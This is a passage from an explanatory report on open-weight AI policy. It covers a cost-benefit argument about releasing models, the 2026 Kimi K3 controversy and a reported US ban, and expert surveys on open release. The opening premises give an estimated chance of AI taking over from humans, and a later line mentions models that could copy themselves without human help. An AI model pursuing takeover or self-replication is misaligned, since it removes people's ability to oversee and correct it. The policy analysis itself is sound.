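1. Such a model would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.
2. If developers kept these models closed, good safeguards could prevent most of those deaths.
3. Much more powerful AI will come later, with roughly a 30% chance of taking over from humans. Counting other dangers too, it can be expected to kill perhaps 20% of humanity.
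4. Open models reduce this later risk, because they help outside researchers study safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. These effects outweigh the harm from helping more people build powerful AI.

The first premise is a rough guess. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3 points or a chance of something deadlier than COVID-19. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact number. If AI can be expected to kill 20% of eight billion people, or 1.6 billion, open models would make up for 100,000 deaths by reducing the later risk by one part in 16,000.

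That makes the fourth premise the weakest. A benefit that small is easy to believe, but so is a harm of the same size, and an increase of one part in 16,000 would double the death toll instead of cancelling it. Greenblatt wrote that he would not fully justify this step. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used R1's weights and mostly worked with much smaller models, so publishing the largest ones might add little. Casper and his co-authors gave R1 more credit for enabling research, but nobody in the exchange gave a count of studies. Another reader worried that a country like North Korea, which probably couldn't build a leading model, could adapt a published one.

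Greenblatt did not campaign for such releases, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thought a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he advised people who worry most about an AI takeover not to campaign against open models at this level. He expected to oppose open release once models could significantly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. He accepted that the benefits of open release would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

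## Kimi K3 and the reported plan for an American ban, 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model close in ability to the best American ones and cheaper to use. Four days later Axios reported that the Trump administration could ban Chinese models, and the same week a White House official accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model. Technology companies responded with a public letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not sign it. By late November the government had not banned Chinese models, but it had tightened its controls on chips, and Congress was considering whether to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and the military.

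### Eleven days without a download

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Within hours the model led a ranking for front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that visitors see), with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 17 July President Xi Jinping opened a large AI conference in Shanghai. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that he urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and presented China as a provider of public goods.

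At that point nobody outside Moonshot could download K3, because the company didn't publish the weights until 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Press reports often failed to distinguish that date from 16 July, when K3 became available on Moonshot's own service. On 24 July, for example, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, wrote in Fortune that K3 "was released July 16". Most of the public argument about K3 as an open model therefore took place before its weights were available.

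The delay gave the British and American testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, time to evaluate K3. On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, they published a joint evaluation and concluded that K3 was well behind other leading models at hacking, as reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Offering a model as a service first lets outsiders test it while the developer can still hold the weights back, though it is unclear whether Moonshot would have done so after a worse result.

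### What Axios reported on 20 July

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) opened by saying that the administration "could ban cutting-edge Chinese AI models". The article then described four measures, all of which officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish a warning about Chinese labs, to discourage American companies from using their models.
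- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who thought regulation would stifle innovation had killed all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, colleagues focused on national security had become more vocal, Chinese models had improved, and new fears about hacking had emerged. Axios concluded that momentum for a ban was building again, but did not report that anyone had drafted a new one.

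An American company needs a licence to send chips or other controlled technology to a firm on the Entity List. The list restricts what Americans supply to a firm, and someone who downloads its published weights supplies almost nothing. Axios wrote that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access" to the labs' models, but any such effect would probably have come mainly from scaring cloud providers and corporate lawyers. The hosting order was harsher than it looks, because nobody can guarantee that a large model is secure.

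One anonymous source told Axios to expect something "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned procurement rules, threats of listing, and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. This was the best forecast in the article but the least suited to a headline. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* emphasized a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* was closer to the source's description.

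### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. *White House* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". GB300s are advanced Nvidia chips that American companies may not sell to Chinese firms. Kratsios had made a more general complaint in April, when *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on a memo about foreign companies' use of American models.

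Moonshot had not disclosed which chips it trained K3 on. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the day of the accusation that it was too early to tell whether the developers of recent Chinese models had been copying OpenAI's models.

Kratsios also defended openness, calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objecting only to covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese firms' conduct amounted to theft. This gave the administration a reason to punish Chinese labs whether or not they published their models' weights.

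### The letter, from 25 signatures to more than 270

On Friday 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The number of signatories depends on the date:

| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Replit |
| 28 July | 77 | OpenAI and Google had joined over the weekend |
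| 2 August | 235 | Amazon had joined |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Anthropic still absent |

The figure for 28 July comes from ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, which counted the names on Nvidia's copy. The next figure comes from Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and the last comes from Microsoft, which later stopped accepting names.

The letter does not mention China, Moonshot or Kimi. It defends open weights in general, although the measures in the news were aimed at Chinese models. This helped attract a broad group of signatories, because a company could sign without saying that Americans should use Chinese software. It also meant that the signatories did not address the government's specific complaints about China, apart from a passage on distillation.

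In that passage they called distillation a widely used technique with a long tradition, and asked lawmakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern and wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies. Kratsios was already making nearly the same distinction by the time the letter appeared, so the letter probably did not cause him to make it.

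They also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They wrote that any protections should be "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

### Amodei's reply

Late on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and explained why he thought such a ban would fail.

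Amodei said his greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for military superiority or to repress its own people. He said it makes no difference whether such a model has open weights, and the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only the Chinese army can use. His lesser fear is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models have serious flaws in their goals. He thinks open weights may add to this danger, whichever country they come from. But he argued that barring American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

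He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But he doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and he rejected their claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop.

Amodei proposed three alternatives to a ban, each of which has critics: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

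**Chips.** Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes AI chips, wanted the United States to embrace Chinese AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* recommended dropping export controls that don't work. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher in Beijing, told the Global Times that Chinese AI does not depend entirely on American computing power. K3 runs on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, but this doesn't show that China could train the next Kimi without Nvidia, because training a model takes far more computing than answering a question. If Kratsios was right about Thailand, companies can get around the existing controls, but Moonshot still needed American chips enough to go abroad for them.

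The two sides are close on distillation, and the difficulty is telling theft from ordinary use. Brockman called it "definitely a technical issue", and Anthropic went on to treat it as one. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October the company stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, and built a system to detect bulk copying. Anthropic said these and other steps cut the reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99%, but also lost it sales and caused some disruption for honest customers. It asked other providers to do the same, since copiers can otherwise move to a less protected service. The White House adviser David Sacks suggested that such defences made government action less urgent.

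The real disagreement was over testing. The signatories wanted rules to come after harm had been demonstrated, while Amodei wanted models tested before release. Nobody can recall published weights, so waiting for harm has the same weakness here as in the 2024 framework for marginal risk. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed that a ban was a terrible idea but said the industry campaign had "overshot its mark" if it meant to exempt open models from rules on risk. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed requiring every model to pass tests on hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market.

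Amodei said less about what should happen to a model that fails. A developer might be able to sell access to a model with dangerous knowledge but be unable to publish it safely. As models improve, mandatory tests could therefore become a ban on the most capable open ones. That may be the right result, but supporters of open release have good reason to ask what Amodei's tests would permit, even though he says he opposes a ban. He also conceded that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part. He thought this might be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

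### What each side stood to gain

On 28 July, Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that she was "not buying what any of these guys are saying". She allowed that some of the concern might be genuine but thought everyone in the debate had a business reason to oppose a ban.

Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. The companies that run these models could become more important to Nvidia as its largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, try to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Replit sells a tool for building software and does not currently make its own models. Its president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models would "apply some price pressure" and that K3 had been "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests.

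OpenAI's interest was less direct. Forlini suggested that it might not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. The Commerce Department had already intervened in this way on 12 June, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials could not have had K3 switched off in this way after 27 July.

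Forlini's argument fits Nvidia and Replit better than OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban would have removed cheap competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios wrote that it could "lock in dominance" by the two companies. Both spoke against it anyway, and people who argue against their own commercial interest usually deserve a little more trust.

There are reasons to limit that credit. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The anonymous source did not name a lab, so this account may not conflict with Amodei's categorical denial. Amodei's three measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. OpenAI signed, but its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thought they discouraged investment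 in better ones.

DoorDash and SpaceX, two of the letter's later signatories, had a stake that few readers would have known about. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and SpaceX bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had built one of its models on a version of Kimi. Congressional investigators wrote to DoorDash and Cursor's maker about their use of Chinese AI.

Reporters covered the 2023 dispute over Llama largely through Turing Award winners, but in July 2026 they relied on officials and executives. The only named person Axios quoted on 20 July was Sacks, who accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Forlini quoted four executives and no independent researcher. These articles quoted almost nobody who could assess how dangerous K3 was and had no commercial or policy interest in the answer.

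### The story outside the United States

The Global Times took most of its facts from Axios, including that officials had blocked the earlier plans, but interpreted them differently. Zhang's article presented the reported ban as a sign of American "anxiety" about losing a technological monopoly, and quoted a Chinese analyst and a Chinese trade researcher to that effect. The Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated this framing a day later in *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026).

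Axios had listed both competition and "fresh cybersecurity fears" among the reasons for the renewed interest in a ban, without ranking them. Zhang left out the cybersecurity fears, while Tom's Hardware, working from the same report, put cybersecurity in its headline as the reason. Readers would therefore have concluded that the United States feared either competition or hackers, depending on which article they read.

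The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, stressed China's growing independence. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported both that the weights had been published and that Alibaba's and Huawei's hardware could run them. The article disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

In Germany, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) led with how China had narrowed the gap from as much as five years to a few months. In Singapore, CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) opened with companies that preferred cheaper Chinese models to stronger American ones. In Ireland, the trade publication TechCentral.ie ran the same opening in *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), below a line about lobbyists who wanted Washington to treat open models as a security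 threat. These are only a few articles, but they all treat K3 mainly as a story about two countries, as DeepSeek's R1 had been in 2025, and the danger of a stranger misusing the weights comes second or not at all.

### Different fears call for different policies

Much of the confusion in July arose because people used "ban" to describe responses to several fears. Two of these fears dominated the debate, and a third became more prominent in the autumn.

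| Fear | Models it applies to | What would help | What barring American firms from Chinese models would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses a downloaded model | Any capable open model, including American ones | Tests before release, stronger safeguards, better defences | Very little, since criminals would ignore it |
| China overtakes the United States | Chinese models, open or closed | Chip controls, action against covert copying, American research | Cost Chinese labs some customers |
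| American firms rely on Chinese models or run ones with hidden flaws | Chinese models in American use | Disclosure, security checks, good American open models | A lot, but companies would pay more for AI |

The evidence on K3 supported the second fear better than the first. K3 did very well at coding but was comparatively weak at hacking in the joint British and American test. A ban meant to prevent misuse would also have to cover American open models of similar ability, which nobody in the administration was proposing. Just Security published a warning that shutting down American open models would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

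Amodei's case against a ban is strong on the first two fears, but he barely addresses the third, which a ban would suit best. Sharma compares Chinese models to the telephone equipment that Huawei sold cheaply around the world: "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded K3 can run it indefinitely without Moonshot's help and can replace it far more easily than a telephone company can replace its network. Hidden flaws are a better reason for concern, because they come with the weights wherever a company runs them.

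Some commentary favoured limits, including Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Brookings argued that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It pointed to high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which had raised prices. By autumn, specialists were asking whether a ban was possible. Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. CBS News's explainer on open-weight models put the emphasis back on manipulation and weak oversight, which are risks of open models from any country.

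### No ban by late November

On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Four months later, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026) that officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies.

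ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reported that on 24 November the Commerce Department had listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power. The department cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not claim in the rule that any diversion had taken place. The listing was unrelated to Alibaba's open models, which Americans remained free to download.

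The government had also tightened controls on chips eight days earlier. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China to identify who is using their computers. Chip sales to Thailand and four other countries now need case-by-case licences. These controls are close to the first of Amodei's three measures, and they address the kind of access that Kratsios had alleged. Huang, the letter's best-known advocate, had lost much of his influence days before the rule came out, when he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

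Officials were considering a milder disclosure rule for Chinese models themselves. Under a plan that the Treasury and the White House science office discussed, companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage the use of these models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters disclosed in the same report that its parent company uses a retrained version of Qwen. In September, Reuters had reported that a federal website was also using an Alibaba model.

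It is hard to say how much the July letter contributed to this outcome. The administration had already rejected similar measures in 2025. In June 2026 it was holding back a listing of DeepSeek while it weighed the risks to trade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). In August the White House set up a process for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release, and left Chinese models to separate talks, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The letter showed officials how many American companies would object, which must have made a ban less attractive. But concern about trade with China and a general dislike of regulation would probably have been enough to delay a ban even without it.

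### Congress turns to government use

Lawmakers concentrated on what the government buys. On 1 October, Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act in the House of Representatives. It would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American company could still sell a product built on Qwen to a bank, but not to a federal agency.

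The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would impose a similar rule on the military and name ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also covers derivative models, which are made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. That closes an obvious loophole but will be hard to enforce, since a model's origins are often difficult to trace. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that, as of mid-October, the full House had passed its own version of the bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee.

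On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published an investigation which found that American businesses already used Chinese open models widely, that much of this use was hard to track, and that no American open model could compete at the same price and performance. Their first recommendations were to build an American alternative and to find out which models were running where. The chairmen compared the situation to the spread of Huawei's equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove.

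American companies had begun to offer alternatives. In October the start-up Reflection AI, backed by about $800 million from Nvidia, released a coding model called Beam with 501 billion parameters. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's newest model beat Ergo on two coding tests. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks usage, were all Chinese.

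### Limits from the Chinese side

That newest model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points that other improvements had added since its predecessor, which scored 33%. Moonshot deserves credit for accepting a weaker product for safety, as critics of open release had long asked developers to do. But it published the weights on 4 November, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

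The Chinese government also proposed controls on 16 October, which would restrict the export of 23 AI technologies as part of a list of 40 items that includes biotechnology and solar power, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that, under the draft, a company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or API. Technology already public through an open release or a paper would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

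The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The exemption protects the copies of Kimi and Qwen that people already have. Even a simple licence requirement for new releases would give Beijing a chance to stop the next one before its developer publishes the weights, which Washington cannot do.

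## Surveys of experts on open release, 2009 to 2026

Most of the experts in these disputes volunteered their opinions or gave them to reporters who asked, so they may not be typical of their field. Surveys can also reach experts who don't speak publicly, but the few that have asked about open release were small. In the most useful one, from 2023, 43 of 51 specialists agreed that companies building AGI should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe. Larger surveys since then have mostly measured worry about AI in general rather than views on open release.

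### Two early polls

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a specialist conference in Washington in March 2009. They asked for the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if an open-source project built the first AGI that could pass the Turing test, which means conversing well enough to seem human. They asked the same question about an AGI built by the US military and one built by a private company seeking profit.

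The answers "diverged wildly", according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary by the same three people. Four participants put the probability above 60% no matter who built the AGI. Four gave the same figure for all three cases, and these two groups may overlap. The others thought the builder mattered but disagreed about which was most dangerous.

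Several participants worried more about the AGI itself, while others worried more about the people who controlled it. Someone worried about those people has an obvious reason to care who can get hold of an AGI. Someone worried about the AGI itself may think that a system nobody can control is about equally dangerous whoever has it, unless they also believe, as Scott Alexander later argued, that openness helps careless developers finish first.

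The sample is too small for reliable percentages, since each of the 21 respondents counts for almost five percentage points. Seventeen were doing AI research, but six were PhD students and one was a patent attorney. *AGI-09 Survey*, a review by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. It is less clear which way this would push their opinion of open-source projects. One of the surveyors, Ben Goertzel, was building an open-source AGI at the time.

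The question was also vague. Some participants asked what "Turing test" meant, and the surveyors told them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. Two participants who agreed about openness could have given very different probabilities if one imagined a good conversationalist and the other a superhuman scientist.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked people at a conference run by their institute at Oxford University who would develop AGI first. Thirty-five people responded, about 41% of those attending. They divided their probabilities among industry, academia, the military or government, a small group or individual, an open-source project, and anything else. They generally gave the most to industry, academia and the military, and less to open-source projects.

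So far the participants have been right that large organisations would lead. But the form treated "industry" and "open source project" as alternatives, and Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are companies that publish their models' weights. Like many people before training a leading model became expensive, the participants thought of an open source project as volunteers writing code together.

One result from Oxford seems to favour openness. Participants who thought an open-source project was more likely to be first also tended to give a higher probability to an "extremely good" outcome. The correlation was 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sandberg and Bostrom compared about 120 pairs of answers, so roughly six would have looked significant by chance. They therefore applied a stricter test, which only this correlation and two others passed.

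That makes a chance result less likely but doesn't show that the participants thought openness would cause the good outcome. People who like open-source projects may simply be more optimistic about technology. Sandberg and Bostrom called their respondents "already self-selected" and advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt".

By 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the practical question had become what researchers should publish. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that year, a strong majority thought research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. This is a mild form of caution, because an institution can review its work and still publish all of it.

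### What 51 specialists agreed to in 2023

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, asked about open release more directly in spring 2023, just after the LLaMA leak. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. They defined AGI labs as companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also counted Microsoft and Meta. Between 26 April and 8 May, 51 of the experts (55%) replied.

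One statement was that "AGI labs should not open-source powerful models ...".

Of the 51 people, 29 strongly agreed, 14 somewhat agreed, one was neutral, six somewhat disagreed and one strongly disagreed. Overall, 84.3% agreed and 13.7% disagreed. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the mean was 1.25, which Schuett and colleagues round to 1.3.

The 13.7% who disagreed were only seven people, but this was still one of the highest rates of disagreement in the survey, where the average was 4.6%. Two statements had higher rates, 16.2% and 15.4%, but each represents only six people, because those statements were optional and fewer respondents rated them. By headcount, the statement on open-sourcing tied for the most disagreement of all 50 with the statement that labs should treat a significant update to a model like a new model.

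Schuett and colleagues titled this statement "No open-sourcing" in their list of statements, but they call it "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the rest of the paper. They explain in a footnote that they changed the title "to avoid misconceptions". The new title is more accurate, since the statement allows for open release, but it also makes the statement sound hard to oppose, because hardly anyone wants a company to publish an unsafe model.

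People disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Under the 2023 statement, a lab must show that a release is safe before making it. A year later NTIA, the agency that advised President Biden on open models, recommended leaving developers free to publish until the evidence justified restrictions. Someone could reasonably reject the statement because of where it places the burden of proof, without being careless about safety.

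Agreement with it is just as hard to interpret. A supporter of openness could agree and think that Llama would easily meet the condition, while someone who wanted AGI labs never to publish another model could agree and think that no lab could meet it. The 43 people who agreed might therefore have disagreed sharply about the next release. A headline such as "84% of experts oppose open-source AI" would misreport the result.

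The survey did not define "powerful" or "sufficiently", which adds to the difficulty. It also did not specify when the labs should start following the advice, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of the period just before AGI. They did not ask for reasons, so we don't know why the seven disagreed.

### More control than open release allows

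Other answers in the same survey arguably reveal more about openness than the statement that mentions it.

| What AGI labs should do | Agreed | Disagreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put suitable safety restrictions on powerful models after deployment, for example on who can use them | 50 of 51 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Closely monitor deployed systems and how people use them | 50 of 51 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages, to a few users first | 47 of 51 | 2 | 1.33 |
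| Have a system intended to track all copies of a powerful model's weights | 30 of 39 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe | 43 of 51 | 7 | 1.25 |
| Strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API | 39 of 51 | 4 | 1.19 |

A lab that publishes a model's weights can't decide who uses it, watch what users do or track every copy. Taken literally, the statements on restrictions, monitoring and tracking are therefore harder to reconcile with open release than the statement on open-sourcing, which makes an exception for safe models. Nobody disagreed with the statement on restrictions, and only one person was neutral. So at least six of the seven people who disagreed with the statement on open-sourcing must have agreed that labs should restrict powerful models after deployment.

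They may have been picturing a model that a company sells as a service, or they may have thought a licence would be restriction enough. Either way, people seem to accept control more readily when a question doesn't mention what they would have to give up for it. Schuett and colleagues thought the statements on deployment got less support than some others because they were too general, and that the right way to deploy a model may depend on the circumstances. They also thought agreement on API access might have been even lower without the word "consider".

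Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should review research for potential harms before publishing it, seven more than agreed about open-sourcing. The result on review parallels one in the 2019 survey.

### Whom the researchers invited

Schuett and colleagues used a purposive sample, choosing people for their expertise instead of drawing names at random. This means a statistician can't estimate how far the result is likely to be from the opinion of the whole field, as they could with a random sample. The 84% describes the 51 people who answered, and how far it applies to anyone else depends on how the researchers chose whom to ask.

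"Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance" surveyed people with expertise in those subjects, and it acknowledges that the list was probably biased towards people the researchers knew. They were less concerned about the small number of replies because, in their view, the 92 people they invited included many of the leading experts in a small field. That is a fair defence of the survey as a measure of what AGI safety specialists think, but it doesn't help much if the question is what AI experts think, since most people who build or study AI have never worked on AGI safety.

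Thirty-three of the 51 respondents allowed the researchers to publish their names, and 11 of those 33 worked at Google DeepMind. The named respondents include Stuart Russell, who later supported California's SB 1047; Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who had led OpenAI's study of GPT-2; and Victoria Krakovna, who wrote about openness in 2016. None of the 33 gave Meta as an employer, but some of the 18 anonymous respondents may have worked there.

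Inviting a different group of people could have changed the result a lot. If 50 people who build open models had also responded, and half of them had agreed with the statement, total agreement would have been 68 out of 101, or 67%.

Respondents from AGI labs did not favour secrecy more than the others did, although several of the labs sell access to closed models. They made up about half of the sample, and their mean score on open-sourcing was 1.24, slightly below the 1.32 of respondents from universities and civil society. The groups were small, and the difference could easily be chance.

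Two reviewers examined the survey in 2025 for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. Both rated it highly but had reservations. One, in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), warned that people already concerned about safety were probably over-represented, and that agreement in the abstract is hard to translate into practice. The reviewer wondered whether respondents would still want outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. For open release, one could similarly ask whether they would still want weights kept private if universities could then no longer study the best models.

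The other reviewer pointed out that Schuett and colleagues took some of their statements from what labs were already doing or planning, so it was not surprising that people at those labs agreed. This criticism applies less to the statement on open-sourcing because the labs had different policies at the time, as Meta's handling of LLaMA showed.

### Agreement about how to judge a release

After 2023, experts came closer to agreeing on how to judge an open release than on whether to make one. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found that, over the previous months, a "high-level consensus" had emerged that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk.

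Someone who endorsed both this consensus and the 2023 statement would sometimes have to choose between them. For example, an open model might be able to help someone plan a cyberattack when several others can do the same. Its marginal risk would be low, so by the consensus standard a developer could reasonably publish it. But the developer could hardly demonstrate that the model is "sufficiently safe".

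The report synthesizes research, and many experts helped write it. It uses the word "consensus" without giving a vote count, so readers can't tell how many people disagreed. The comments to NTIA showed that the marginal risk approach had broad support by then.

A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described marginal risk more cautiously, as one possible approach. It also noted a new question, whether some open models should have to meet special requirements, but did not report how many of its experts thought they should.

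### A poll built from quotations

One recent result seems to answer the question about a ban directly. In the paper on bond markets, Björkegren mentions "a poll of AI experts" that is split on whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction. It would be striking if experts really were divided even about those models.

The poll comes from YouCongress, a website where anyone can vote on policy questions or delegate their vote to someone else. The site works out the positions of experts and public figures from their quotations, each of which needs a source, rather than sending a questionnaire to a sample of experts. An AI system now searches for the quotations, and people check them. Until September 2025, the site also opened its polls with AI-generated opinions in the names of well-known people, which it has since removed.

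The method produces a useful collection of public statements, but it can't measure how common an opinion is. It leaves out experts who have said nothing quotable, which is most of them. People who campaign or run companies are the easiest to include because they often talk to the press, but a good survey is supposed to balance their views with those of less vocal experts.

The people quoted were also rarely answering the question on the page. One may have called publishing dangerous models reckless without wanting a law against it, and another may have praised open source while thinking of Llama. Both still have to be assigned a position on models that can help make weapons. The result arguably shows only that prominent people have said conflicting things about open models, which was already known.

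### Worry about AI is a separate question

The larger surveys of recent years asked experts how dangerous AI is. People often cite the results in arguments about regulation, but a researcher who fears catastrophe does not necessarily oppose open release.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work in AI, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers who answered came from a fellowship that Field belonged to. About 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.71 out of 5. Academics averaged 3.95 and people in industry 3.71, so the majority did not depend on the safety researchers.

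But 43% of the same respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". This and the earlier figure add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views can be compatible, since a person can think the risks are exaggerated in public and still want engineers to take them seriously. It is therefore hard to tell what someone would do from their agreement with one statement that is easy to accept.

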